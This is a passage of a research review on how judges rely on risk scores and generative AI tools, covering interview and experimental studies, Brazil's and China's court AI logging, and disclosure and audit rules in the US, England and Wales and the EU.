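The Dane County researchers could measure a printout's net effect on one judge's decisions, but not what the judge thought of it. Other researchers have interviewed judges or listened to them work through invented cases. Judges' accounts can explain why a tool has no effect, but they are a less reliable measure of influence because advice can sway people without their noticing.

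### A recommendation that Pennsylvania's judges didn't look for

Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties about the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which the state introduced in July 2020. She also spoke to three probation officers and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission. (That makes 22 people, although the paper's abstract gives 23.)

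The instrument gives each defendant between 0 and 18 points for facts such as age, gender and prior convictions, then sorts the totals into low, typical and high risk. Judges see neither the points nor the category. Their sentencing form says "Additional Information" for defendants at low or high risk and "NA" for the rest. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a presentence report, which might help the judge identify someone suitable for an alternative sentence. An earlier version showed judges the score, but the commission removed it after more than 100 overwhelmingly negative public comments.

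Only two of the 15 judges said they regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could recall a case where it had affected whether they ordered a report. Five judges called it "useless" or "worthless". Their most common complaint was that it didn't help with anything they needed to decide. Some judges ordered reports in every trial case, some only in serious ones and some almost never, and none of them wanted to change. Nearly half didn't find the reports useful either, since in many counties a judge could learn the same things by talking to the defendant.

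Many judges also knew very little about the tool. Several asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the form, and one, who did not believe the county used such a tool, phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission's staff blamed the pandemic for disrupting their information campaign. But more training might not have helped much, since one judge had an online training session running in the background while talking to Pruss.

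Broader objections to risk scores tended to come up later in the interviews. About half the judges worried that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity, and others mentioned racial bias or trusted their own experience more. Some objected to the delay, because a report can take 60 days or longer, which a low-risk defendant might spend in jail. But most judges wanted more data at sentencing, and a self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment preferred a more detailed tool that the county's probation department already used. Pruss therefore attributes the tool's non-use mainly to how officials designed and introduced it, and less to a general distrust of algorithms.

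Only 17% of the 86 judges she approached took part. The low response rate probably doesn't undermine the main finding, because judges interested in risk assessment were more likely to agree to an interview, and some who declined said they didn't know enough about the tool. The commission's data also showed no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports.

Pruss argues that her findings, together with studies from other states, support abolishing recidivism risk tools because they cost a lot and have shown little benefit. The Pennsylvania evidence adds only a little to that argument, because the state's tool did not show its score and gave advice only about whether to order a report. In Kentucky, judges heard a risk level and a recommendation about bail itself, and many changed their bail terms.

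The interviews also give reason to be cautious about how judges describe themselves. Nine judges said that judges don't like being told what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them. Another judge pointed out that people know the words "Additional Information" come from a risk tool and may take them as a sign of danger. A judge who reacted that way could still sincerely report ignoring the tool.

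### Eight judges and a hypothetical record

Yacoby, Green and colleagues asked eight state court judges to think aloud while deciding whether to release invented defendants (*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, 2022). All worked in districts that used the PSA, and they averaged 16 years on the bench. Each judge completed four or five cases on average in about an hour on Zoom.

For each defendant, the judge saw the charge, the risk factors, the PSA scores and a recommendation from A (least restrictive) to F, then made a decision. The researchers then showed the judge a *counterfactual explanation* and asked whether the judge wanted to revise the decision. This explanation lists single changes to the defendant's record that would have changed the recommendation. For the shoplifter in the earlier PSA example, the explanation would show that without the old jail sentence, Dane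 County's grid would have recommended a signature bond instead of cash bail. A judge who considers that sentence trivial might then give the recommendation less weight.

The four judges in the first round, all from one Mountain state, mostly mistook the hypothetical changes in the explanations for facts. They thought the defendant's record had been wrong or had changed, and revised their decisions to match. In a real hearing, a judge who made this mistake could jail someone because of a conviction that exists only in the explanation. Once the researchers cleared up the confusion, the judges ignored the explanations.

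Yacoby and colleagues suspected that their instructions had caused these problems. For the second round, with four judges from a Southwestern state, they added a live presentation that included concrete ways to use an explanation. These judges could describe the idea correctly, but they made the same mistake when they reached the cases. After another correction, they too ignored the explanations. Only one of the eight judges described a use for the explanations. If a small change to the record made the recommendation jump several steps, this judge would want to know what was wrong with the PSA.

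Yacoby and colleagues think legal training may be the reason. Lawyers learn to ask whether a victim would have escaped injury if the defendant had acted differently. The explanations instead changed the defendant's past to show how the software worked, and these judges thought that made him a different defendant.

The results were consistent, but the study included only eight judges. The researchers recruited them partly through referrals, and even a random sample of eight could miss a response that occurs in about 30% of judges. The results also apply only to the explanations. The judges had seen the PSA's recommendation before making their first decision, so comparing their two decisions cannot show whether the recommendation influenced them.

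The judges' comments suggest that PSA recommendations sometimes influenced their decisions. One judge claimed never to look at the recommendations when deciding in court. Another accepted them at the extremes of the scale and examined the individual risk factors only for cases in the middle. A third considered the risk factors the most important part of the report but, for consistency, tended to adopt the recommendation when it was close to their own view.

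A fourth judge said that officials had asked judges to defer to the PSA so that the officials could assess how well it worked. One of the researchers had attended the training and heard the trainers tell judges that they kept full discretion, but that nobody could evaluate the PSA if judges never followed it. The judge nevertheless felt obliged to defer, even when a recommendation seemed too demanding for a defendant. A written policy that preserves discretion is therefore poor evidence that judges feel free to exercise it.

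This misunderstanding could also distort research. If judges follow a tool because they think an evaluation requires it, they will agree with it more often, and the evaluators may attribute the increase to the tool's advice. This still counts as reliance because the judges' decisions have changed, but it may not last after the evaluation ends.

### Deciding, seeing the advice, and deciding again

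To measure the effect of the recommendation, Yacoby and colleagues would have needed an earlier decision based only on the facts of the case. Many laboratory studies collect one by asking participants to decide before they see the advice and letting them revise afterward.

When the answers are numbers, such as a probability or a sentence in months, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*:

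Weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a judge estimates a defendant's chance of missing court at 20%, sees the tool's estimate of 40%, and revises to 25%. The weight of advice is (25 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.25, meaning the judge moved a quarter of the way toward the tool's estimate. A value of 0 means the judge didn't move, and 1 means the judge adopted the tool's number. The measure is undefined when the judge's first estimate equals the tool's, and unstable when the two are close. A judge who goes from 39% to 42% after advice of 40% has a weight of 3, and a few such cases can dominate an average.

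A judge can also give advice some weight without changing the decision. If the judge in the example jails people only when their risk is above 30%, moving from 20% to 25% makes no difference to the defendant. If the judge had started at 28% and again moved a quarter of the way toward 40%, the new estimate would be 31%, and the defendant would go to jail. The weight of advice is 0.25 in both cases, but only the second involves reliance as defined earlier.

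It probably also matters whether judges see the advice before or after making an initial decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments in which jurors and professional judges showed *anchoring*, a tendency to stay close to the first number they see. Experiments that ask for a decision first may therefore underestimate reliance in courts where judges receive the score with the case file. Researchers can test this by showing a random half of participants the advice first, but Yacoby and colleagues didn't vary the order.

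### Planting wrong advice

Weight of advice doesn't show whether a participant was right to shift their answer toward the advice. Researchers can test this by using cases with known answers and giving wrong advice in some of them.

Suppose two judges decide the same 100 test cases, each with two possible answers. The advice is right in 80 cases and wrong in the other 20, where researchers have planted an error. Before seeing any advice, each judge is right in 70% of both groups. For each judge, there are then 24 cases in which correct advice could fix a mistake and 14 in which wrong advice could cause one.

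| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (24 chances) | 12 | 18 |
| Switches to wrong advice (14 chances) | 7 | 1 |
| Total decisions changed | 19 | 19 |
| Correct before advice | 70 | 70 |
| Correct after advice | 75 | 87 |

Both judges change 19 decisions, so they look equally reliant on the tool. The planted errors show that judge A follows the tool in half of all disagreements, whether or not the tool is right, while judge B nearly always recognizes bad advice. Judge B's reliance is therefore much closer to appropriate.

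Judge A's seven bad switches don't yet prove automation bias, because the table doesn't show whether A checked the file. Researchers could test this by giving judges a case in which the report lists two missed court dates but the attached docket shows none, and logging who opens the docket. A judge who accepts the report without opening the docket shows automation bias, while one who reads the docket and still follows the recommendation has a different reason, perhaps the fear of blame that McLaughlin and Spiess describe.

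The number of planted errors affects the results. Participants who notice that one recommendation in five is wrong will probably start checking every recommendation, whereas a judge whose tool has been right for months may not. Planting an error in a real defendant's case would be indefensible, so this method has to use invented or closed cases.

### Early experiments with lay participants

Much of the experimental research on risk scores has used members of the public, including a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. Participants in that experiment changed 7% of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. The 7% is a share of all predictions, including those that already matched the advice. If participants had initially disagreed with the algorithm in, say, 28% of cases, they would have changed their predictions in a quarter of those.

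Green and Chen (2019) compared people who received algorithmic advice with a control group that didn't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the advice made predictions more accurate, but that participants still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but Yacoby and colleagues note that participants were more inclined to raise their risk estimates in response to it when the defendant was Black.

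According to McLaughlin and Spiess, later work by Green and Chen (2021) found that a risk assessment may make people too sensitive to risk at the expense of other factors in the decision. Yacoby and colleagues cite Green and Chen's experiments as evidence that people tend to underestimate how much algorithmic advice affects them. This is a good reason to doubt a judge who says "I never look at it", especially since judges may want to protect their reputation for independence.

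Lay participants are poor substitutes for judges in other ways. They have no legal training or bail court experience, and they usually see only a short list of relevant facts. A judge also reads police reports, hears lawyers' arguments and sees the defendant in person. With so much else to consider, a judge might pay less attention to a score, or might welcome it as a simple summary.

### Law students checking a generative tool

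Most of these experiments gave people a number or a recommendation based on one. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested a generative AI tool they had developed with judges and research attorneys at the Los Angeles County Superior Court. The tool helps staff review debt collection cases in which the company that bought the debt asks to win by default, usually because the defendant never responded. For each legal requirement, it recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and quotes supporting passages from the filings.

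The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case, and decided whether each one met seven requirements. Three research assistants had independently reviewed every case, and their majority view counted as the correct answer.

Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about 13 seconds (26%) less time. They did especially well on tasks that required searching many pages. For example, accuracy in checking the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt rose from 86% to 95%.

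Worledge and colleagues used the tool's own mistakes rather than planted errors. Its accuracy on each requirement implies roughly 100 mistakes in 1,428 recommendations. Students caught most of them, but on the cases where the tool was wrong, students who had it did slightly worse overall than students who didn't, which suggests that it misled some of them. The benefit from its correct recommendations was larger than this harm. Because different students worked with and without the tool, the comparison shows only the net effect, not which students would have made the same mistake unaided.

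A tool's own mistakes are more realistic than planted ones, but researchers can't choose how many there are or what kind. They also can't choose the number or kind of defects in the cases themselves. Of 18 cases in which the company requested more than its original complaint allowed, students with the tool caught 17 and those without it caught 11. Of 19 cases with a defect involving the debtor's address, students with the tool caught 12 and those without it caught 13. With so few examples, a difference of one case isn't meaningful, and even the larger difference is imprecise.

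The students also worked in better conditions than the court's staff, who have about four minutes per case and no standard checklist. The court had granted all 92 requests in a sample of real cases, including six with defects that should have prevented a judgment. Staff might therefore gain more from the tool than the students did, but they might also have less time to click on a citation, which is the safeguard the tool depends on.

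### Practicing judges with a chatbot

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half of the country's total. The tool it tested, JudgeGPT, is a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes and adds the ten most relevant passages to each question. The researchers randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive the tool and training in how to use it, 180 to receive the tool and a general course on technology and law, and 182 to receive only the general course.

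Training judges on the tool led them to use it much more. They logged in about 56 times and sent 212 prompts on average, compared with ten logins and 25 prompts for those who took the general course. Judges mostly used the tool to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. The training seems to have shifted use toward improving text and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify.

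Courts with more trained judges also closed more cases. At the median level of exposure, where about 20% of judges had the tool and the training, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 closed cases fell by less than 1%.

The size of that gain is a reason for caution. If the 20% of judges with the tool produced the whole 6.3%, each would have had to close about 30% more cases. They averaged only about five prompts a week over the first 40 weeks, which seems too little to explain that increase. The estimate also compares districts before and after the rollout, with only one year of data afterward, so it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of randomly assigned judges. Mehmood and colleagues report that it held up in several statistical checks, but something else may have changed in the districts with more trained judges.

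In the later survey, 55% of the judges who had not received JudgeGPT said they frequently used generative AI, presumably other products, so this was not a clean comparison between judges with and without AI.

The researchers also checked whether quality had fallen in the opinions judges submitted for the course. A language model compared each judge's opinions from before and after the training. It picked the later opinion as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges trained on the tool and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. This is some evidence that the writing didn't get worse, but a well-written opinion can still reach the wrong result.

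None of these outcomes measures reliance on the tool's answers. The experiment's results cover what judges asked, how many cases their courts closed and how they wrote, but not how often they caught a false answer or changed a ruling because of a true one. Researchers might be able to partly test reliance by identifying wrong answers in the chat logs and checking whether the same mistakes appear in the judges' later opinions.

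Few, if any, published experiments appear to test directly whether practicing judges or law clerks catch a generative tool's errors. The Los Angeles experiment tested error detection with students, and the Pakistani one tested working judges but didn't measure error detection, so their results can't simply be combined. Both also used older models, and newer ones may make fewer or less obvious mistakes.

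### What a test case leaves out

Participants deciding a test case can reject a tool's recommendation without risking public criticism, so experiments may underestimate how often judges follow a tool to avoid blame. Experiments could also overestimate automation bias, because participants who know that no real defendant will go to jail may check the file less carefully than a judge would in court.

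Participants also know they are being observed. A judge who has to think aloud will probably read more carefully than usual, and may give reasons that make the decision sound independent of the tool. The JudgeGPT experiment reduces this problem because it recorded months of everyday use, although the judges knew they were in a study. Recording decisions without asking for explanations would also help.

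Courts that already test AI tools on closed cases could run a more realistic experiment at little extra cost. They could give judges old motions they haven't seen, along with AI-written memos, some containing a planted error. The judges would have the right training and the full file, and no litigant could be harmed. If the judges had only their usual amount of time, the court would also learn whether they still check the memos when they are busy.

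## Court-run systems in Brazil and China: registers and usage logs

A court that runs its own AI tool can record how judges use it in real cases, without recruiting anyone for an experiment. Courts in Brazil and China build or commission many of their own tools. Outsiders normally see only the signed ruling, but court administrators could log who opened a draft, which model wrote it and how much of it reached the ruling. However, late in 2025 about half of the Brazilian courts that used generative AI had no automatic log of its use in rulings.

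### What Brazilian courts must record

Brazil's heavy caseload gives its courts a strong reason to automate. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) reports about 83.8 million active cases and an average of 8.6 final rulings per judge per working day. The National Council of Justice (CNJ) supervises every court except the Supreme Court but decides no cases itself. The CNJ's central database, CODEX, holds documents and case data from more than 337 million proceedings.

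Individual courts still build most of the tools. The CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) counted 157 AI projects in 43 courts, and courts had developed 99 of them without outside partners. Of the 157 projects, 69 summarize documents and 56 generate text such as draft orders and judgments. The Rio de Janeiro state court, for example, has a generative AI assistant called ASSIS. The Supreme Court's tool, MarIA, came out of a public call to companies, according to Itabira Online, and is outside the CNJ's authority.

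The CNJ's binding rules, *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025*, ban software that supports rulings by predicting crime or reoffending from people's traits or behavior. The ban would probably exclude COMPAS and the PSA, so Brazil's logs provide evidence about generative AI but not about risk scores.

A judge who uses generative AI to help write a ruling may choose whether to mention it in the text. Either way, the court's internal system must automatically log the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. If the judge does not mention it, a losing party may have no way to learn that AI was used, even though the court has a record of it.

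Some use may not be logged. If a court offers no AI tool of its own, judges and staff may subscribe to a commercial one, provided they take training and report their use to the court, which then depends on those reports. Prompts may also be missing, because software that courts buy must offer the option of not storing them or of deleting them. This protects confidential files, but a court that chose the option could later prove that a judge had used AI without being able to reconstruct what the judge asked.

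The table compares what the resolution gives each side.

| Information | Court administration | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools courts have | National register | A list the CNJ must publish, with risk levels |
| Which model and version is running | Court's own records | Main screen of the electronic case system |
| Whether AI helped write a particular ruling | Automatic log | Only if the judge mentions it |
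| Harm or malfunction | Report to a national committee within 72 hours | No general right to the report |
| Impact assessment of a high-risk tool | Full assessment | Summary, which may leave out confidential data |

### The Sinapses register

Sinapses began as a platform for storing, training and auditing AI models, and Resolution 615 also makes it the national catalog. Courts must register a low-risk tool before putting it into regular use and a high-risk tool before starting to develop it. People who want to use the platform itself must fill in a request form, according to CNJ's *Plataforma Sinapses / Inteligência Artificial*, so most outsiders will depend on the published list.

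High-risk uses require regular audits and an impact assessment. They include weighing evidence and reaching conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts. Summarizing documents and drafting supporting text on the judge's instructions are low-risk. Courts classify their own tools, but a national committee can overrule them. In the CNJ count, courts rated 108 projects low-risk and six high-risk, and had not yet assessed 40. One court chose "medium", a level the resolution doesn't define.

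The boundary between high-risk and low-risk uses is hard to apply to drafting tools. A draft judgment that grants a claim contains a conclusion about how the law applies to the facts, which is on the high-risk list. But if the judge had already decided to grant the claim and told the software to write up the reasons, the same draft would fit the low-risk description. Distinguishing the two cases would require a log that keeps the judge's instructions.

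Many courts had not used the register. Of the 157 projects, 51 were in Sinapses. Courts planned to add another 42 soon and did not intend to add 21. Only 13 projects had public performance reports, while 53 had internal ones. Only two projects listed an algorithmic impact assessment among their documentation, although six were rated high-risk. These figures are from November 2025, about four months before the deadline for existing tools to comply with the resolution, so courts may have closed some of the gaps since.

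CNJ's *Ata n. 2395889* (2025), the minutes of its AI committee's November meeting, records a proposal that courts list their AI systems on their own websites, with each system's purpose and stage. A month later, the committee discussed a "Sinapses 2.0" that courts would update continuously instead of answering annual surveys (CNJ's *Ata n. 2429823* (2025)).

Resolution 615 doesn't require external audits of registered tools, but the court or the committee can decide to have one. The committee's voting members are CNJ councillors and staff, judges and representatives of judicial schools. Representatives of the bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society may speak but not vote. The bar, prosecutors and public defenders have a right to see audit and monitoring reports, which gives some people outside the judiciary a way to check a tool.

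### How much Brazil's official figures show

In November 2025, the CNJ asked 51 courts whether their systems log the use of generative AI in rulings and other judicial acts. The shares come from the CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), and the numbers of courts are calculated from them.

| Answer | Courts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic log for audit | 16 | 31.4% |
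| No specific log | 13 | 25.5% |
| Log in development | 4 | 7.8% |
| Not applicable, no generative AI | 18 | 35.3% |

Of the 33 courts where the question applied, 16 (48%) had a log. Only 14 of the 51 courts regularly produced statistics on the use of their AI tools. Another 12 reported using AI through personal accounts, free or paid, which a court's own log would probably not record.

The CNJ based these figures on forms that courts filled in themselves, 78% of which were completed by IT staff. Neither of its two reports describes an outside check of the answers. Some of the numbers also conflict. According to the December minutes, 28% of courts have no automatic log, but according to the report, 31.4% have one. The project report gives a total of 157 projects started in 2024 and 2025, but its yearly table adds up to 128. These mistakes don't change the general picture, but an outside reviewer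 could easily have caught them.

The project count isn't a good measure of growth either, because the 157 projects came from 43 courts, while an earlier survey found 140 projects across 94 judicial bodies (CNJ's *Boletim Técnico # 143* (2025)).

CNJ's *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (2024) surveyed judges and staff about their individual use of generative AI. About half reported having used it, according to Justen (2026). Like the US federal survey, it relies on self-reports. Automatic logs could replace these with a count of the rulings in which AI was used, at least for tools that the court runs.

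### China's similar-case tools and the Shenzhen system

Chinese courts have adopted AI widely, partly to make rulings more consistent. Ferrari and colleagues describe a national "smart court" program and a Same Type Case Reference system, which finds and analyzes similar cases and drafts judgments. Their account of China relies only on public documents and other people's research, whereas for Brazil they could draw on Ferrari's experience as a federal judge there.

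A similar-case tool generally extracts features of the new case, such as the charge and the amount stolen, and ranks past judgments by how closely they match. Some Chinese courts also use software that warns a judge when a proposed sentence is unusual. Suppose a judge enters 30 months for a theft, and the software finds that 90% of similar defendants got between 12 and 24 months. The software issues a warning, and the judge lowers the sentence to 24 months.

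If the system keeps both entries, its log records the judge's decision before and after the advice in the same case, which ordinary court records do not. But judges will learn where the limits are. A judge who would have chosen 30 months may enter 24 from the start to avoid a warning. The log then shows no warning and no change, even though the software has shortened the sentence by six months. A fall in warnings could therefore mean that judges rely on the system more.

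A Chinese judge's duty to explain a departure depends partly on the type of case the search finds. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2020 guiding opinions, courts should normally follow "guiding cases", which that court has selected as models. If a party cites one, the judgment must state whether the court followed it and why. Other similar cases are only for reference, and the court can answer arguments about them less formally. The opinions require courts to answer the parties, but they don't generally require judges to explain every rejection of a software suggestion. Individual courts may set stricter rules.

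Shenzhen's Intermediate Court has put a language model into its trial system. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, report that the system covers 85 steps in handling a case and almost all civil and commercial cases. They took both claims from earlier publications and did not test them against court records, so their article is not an outside check.

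The figures also describe a system's coverage, not what judges do with its output. A system can cover every commercial case in a city because it sorts the filings, even if judges discard all its draft judgments. To show how much judges use the drafts, the court would have to publish how many the system produced and how many of those were opened by judges. Even those numbers would not show how many decisions the drafts changed.

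### What a usage log would have to contain

The log that Resolution 615 requires can be as simple as a label on a ruling showing that AI helped write it. Such labels would measure use better than the detection software outsiders run on published opinions, but they can't measure reliance. A more detailed log could track a draft from the first request to the signature.

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
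|---|---|---|
| Draft opened | Whether anyone in chambers saw the output | A clerk may have opened it and told the judge the result |
| Time before acceptance | Whether there was time to check | The window may have been open during lunch |
| Share of text kept | How much of the wording came from the draft | Who chose the outcome |
| Sources opened | Whether someone looked at the cited documents | Reading on paper, or opening a file without reading it |
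| Corrections made | Which errors somebody noticed | Errors and omissions that nobody noticed |

The share of text kept is the easiest of these to turn into a single number:

Text retention = words of the draft that remain in the signed ruling / words in the draft

Courts would need to save the draft exactly as the judge saw it, along with the instructions, the model version and the signed text. They would also need to record whether a judge or a staff member took each action. This matters in Brazil, where 126 of the 157 projects are for court staff, 120 are for judges, and many serve both.

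### Two judges who keep 95% of a draft

Suppose two judges get identical 1,000-word drafts in identical disputes over a rental deposit. The draft orders the landlord to repay 3,000 reais and cites five documents. The correct amount is 2,000 reais, and the error comes from a misreading of the lease.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening the draft to signing | 38 minutes | 2 minutes |
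| Cited documents opened | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Words of the draft replaced | 50 | 50 |
| Content of the changes | Corrects the amount and explains the lease | Changes the heading and some phrasing |
| Text retention | 95% | 95% |
| Amount ordered | 2,000 reais | 3,000 reais |

Text retention is the same for Judge A, who checked the draft and fixed its error, and Judge B, who signed it without checking. The two differ in the other rows, and automation bias would produce a record like Judge B's. Retention may also stay above 90% when a judge reverses the draft's ruling by changing "granted" to "denied" and rewriting one short paragraph of reasons.

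Even the full log doesn't establish whether Judge A relied on the draft. The judge may have had no view on whether the landlord should pay anything before reading the proposal in the draft, and then found that the documents supported it. In that case, the draft could have determined the outcome even though the judge checked it carefully.

Signing speed is also an ambiguous sign of reliance. At 8.6 final rulings per eight-hour day, a Brazilian judge has about 56 minutes for each, minus the time spent on hearings and interim orders. Judges with hundreds of nearly identical cases may reasonably spend only a few minutes on each draft. Flagging every quick signature in a log would catch many of these judges along with those who never check the drafts.

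The court could measure reliance more closely by borrowing the decide-then-revise method from laboratory studies. Before the draft appears, the judge would select "grant" or "deny" as a provisional outcome with one extra click, and the log would record whether the signed ruling differs. If 50 of 1,000 decisions changed, measured reliance would be 5%.

Choosing a provisional outcome before seeing the draft may change how judges treat it. The court could test this by asking for a provisional outcome in only a random half of cases and comparing how often final decisions agree with the drafts in each half.

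### When administrators can read the logs

Detailed logs would also let administrators watch individual judges. The CNJ can take over disciplinary cases, remove judges from their posts and impose other sanctions, as Ramos (2026) explains in *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial*. Resolution 615 describes the committee's monitoring as non-disciplinary, but lets the committee report irregularities to whichever body can act on them.

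Judges can face pressure to rely on AI even without the threat of discipline. At its November 2025 meeting, the committee discussed linking its monitoring of AI adoption to a technology governance index and an awards program for courts. If a court's score improved when its judges used more AI, its president would have a reason to ask why one judge rewrites every AI draft, and that judge might start accepting drafts to avoid being asked. In China, the 2020 guiding opinions let court presidents and division heads use their supervisory powers to order a search for similar cases, and Zhang and Xu report that judges see the push for consistency as a threat to their independence.

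Officials sometimes answer concerns about independence by pointing out that the judge still makes the decision. FIEC (2026) reports that the CNJ's president gave this assurance about Atalaia, a tool for spotting abusive lawsuits. The assurance addresses the fear that software will replace judges, but it leaves open whether superiors will use the software's records against them.

Surveillance would also make the data less accurate. Judges who know that someone is counting opened sources can click on all five documents without reading them, and judges who worry about high retention can reword sentences without changing their meaning. The log would then show more checking than took place.

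One proposed safeguard is to publish figures only for groups of judges. The groups have to be large and stable, or readers may be able to work out an individual judge's figure. For example, a court might report average retention of 70% for ten judges, and then 68% for the nine who remain after one retires. If the nine haven't changed their habits, the retired judge's figure was 10 × 70 − 9 × 68 = 88%. In Brazil, publishing by court unit would reveal first-instance judges' figures directly, because each of these judges runs a separate unit.

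Delayed release would keep a judge's habits from becoming an issue while a case or an appeal is pending. But after two years the court may have replaced the model, so the findings would come too late to fix it. Neither delay nor aggregation protects judges from administrators who can read the raw log the day it is made.

Custody by an independent body addresses that problem. The court's software would send the logs straight to an organization that neither the court administration nor the vendor controls. That organization would replace judges' names with codes, publish group statistics and let approved researchers study the rest. Brazil's national committee would not currently qualify, because a CNJ councillor chairs it and its outside members have no vote. The custodian would also need legal protection against demands for the data in disciplinary cases. Such demands could arise wherever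 the law requires logs, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems.

A drawback of independent custody is that a court president could no longer use the logs to identify a judge who signs every draft within two minutes. The custodian could instead send each judge a private report comparing their checking of drafts with the average for similar cases. That would give Judge B a chance to notice the problem without giving a superior a way to punish Judge A for being slow.

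## Who may audit a court: disclosure rules, judicial independence and the EU AI Act

A usage log helps outsiders only if they, or someone independent acting for the public, have a right to read it. Brazil's rules require logs but leave them mostly with the courts. The United States, England and Wales, and the European Union differ in what a court must disclose and who may check it.

| | US federal courts | England and Wales | European Union, from December 2027 |
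|---|---|---|---|
| Must a judge tell the parties about AI use? | No, though guidance suggests considering it | Not generally | Yes, if a high-risk tool assists a decision about a person |
| Who approves a tool? | Each court sets its own policy | A steering group that a judge chairs | The supplier certifies it, and the court registers its use |
| Must anyone keep usage logs? | No general rule | No reported rule | Yes, for at least six months |
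| Who outside the courts can check? | Nobody routinely, though Congress can ask questions | Nobody routinely, though Parliament can ask questions | A regulator can examine the tool but may not interfere with judging |

### Federal courts in the United States

The administrative office of the federal courts issued interim guidance on AI on July 31, 2025, which its director, Robert Conrad, described to Senator Grassley that October. The guidance warns against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, recommends that users verify AI output, and suggests that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI. A judge who considers disclosure and decides against it has therefore complied. CDO Magazine's *Federal Courts Tap Task Force to Create Stronger AI Guidance* (2025) reported that judges were looking to a task force for firmer guidance.

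The Freedom of Information Act doesn't give the public access to federal courts' records about AI tools, because it applies to federal agencies and its definition of an agency excludes the courts. The annual inventories in which federal agencies list their AI systems also cover only the executive branch. The Justice Department's inventory would have to include a tool used by its immigration judges, who are executive officials, but no inventory has to include one used by a federal district judge.

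State rules can allow more access. Rule 10.500 of the California Rules of Court gives the public access to courts' administrative records, such as contracts, but not to records of judges' deliberations. A reporter could therefore find out which AI tool a court bought but have no right to see how a judge used it.

Anyone may also file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge, but other judges handle it and may dismiss it if it directly concerns the merits of a ruling. They could therefore dismiss a litigant's complaint that AI had produced a badly reasoned opinion without the litigant learning whether AI was involved.

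Federal rulemaking is unlikely to change this. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving their AI project, partly because of the burden on litigators. The best-known proposal, draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707, would set reliability standards for machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. Even if the courts adopted it, the rule wouldn't regulate how judges use AI in chambers, so litigants would learn nothing about the tools a judge uses.

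### One judge's statement and one state's bill

In August 2026, Judge Sarah Smith of Madison County, Illinois, added a disclosure of her own AI use to her standing order, the instructions she gives lawyers in all her cases. She already required lawyers to tell opposing counsel if they used AI to summarize client records, generate evidence or answer the other side's written questions. She told the National Law Review that it would be unfair to expect disclosure from lawyers but not from herself.

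In her statement, she describes AI as a "productivity tool" for administrative and drafting work, such as editing and summarizing, and promises that she never delegates decisions to it. In the interview, she said that she mainly uses Westlaw's CoCounsel and that it has helped her research the law, organize complex cases and find weaknesses in holdings by testing them against case law.

A tool that finds weaknesses in a holding can change a judge's decision even if she doesn't delegate it, so Smith's promise not to delegate decisions doesn't rule out reliance. A lawyer who read a statement like hers would know that the tool could change the result in any case before the judge, but not whether it had changed the result in the lawyer's own case.

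The statement is still useful because it identifies a judge and commits her publicly to certain limits, which no confidential survey does. But no outside body checks whether she keeps to those limits.

A New York Senate bill, S.10741, proposed by Senator Michelle Hinchey, would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly include, rely on or adopt fabricated legal authority in a ruling. Outsiders could check this rule. The bill is narrower than the Observer Today headline *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) suggests, because using AI would not be misconduct in itself. It also excuses good-faith interpretation and immaterial clerical errors.

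Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, so enforcement could begin without opening a judge's files. The state's Commission on Judicial Conduct, which already investigates complaints against judges, would consider how many citations were fabricated and how much they mattered. Proving that the judge was reckless would be harder and might require evidence about how chambers prepared the ruling. The bill covers only the errors that are easiest to find, so it would not apply to a judge who accepted an AI tool's wrong reading of a real case, or who never saw the winning argument because a summary left it out.

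### England and Wales: oversight by judges

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) applies to judges and their staff. It makes judges personally responsible for whatever they issue and requires them to check AI output for accuracy before relying on it. On disclosure, it follows the traditional position that judges are "not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment.

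The same guidance lists summarizing as a potentially useful task but says judges must always read the underlying documents. A judge who reads both should notice if the summary omits an argument, but a litigant cannot tell whether the judge read the documents or only the summary.

On October 9, 2026, Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, added a second document, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which covers how the courts adopt, oversee and review AI tools. It "complements, and does not overlap with" the guidance, so the position on describing preparatory work appears to stand. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes a general commitment to transparency, evaluation and open justice.

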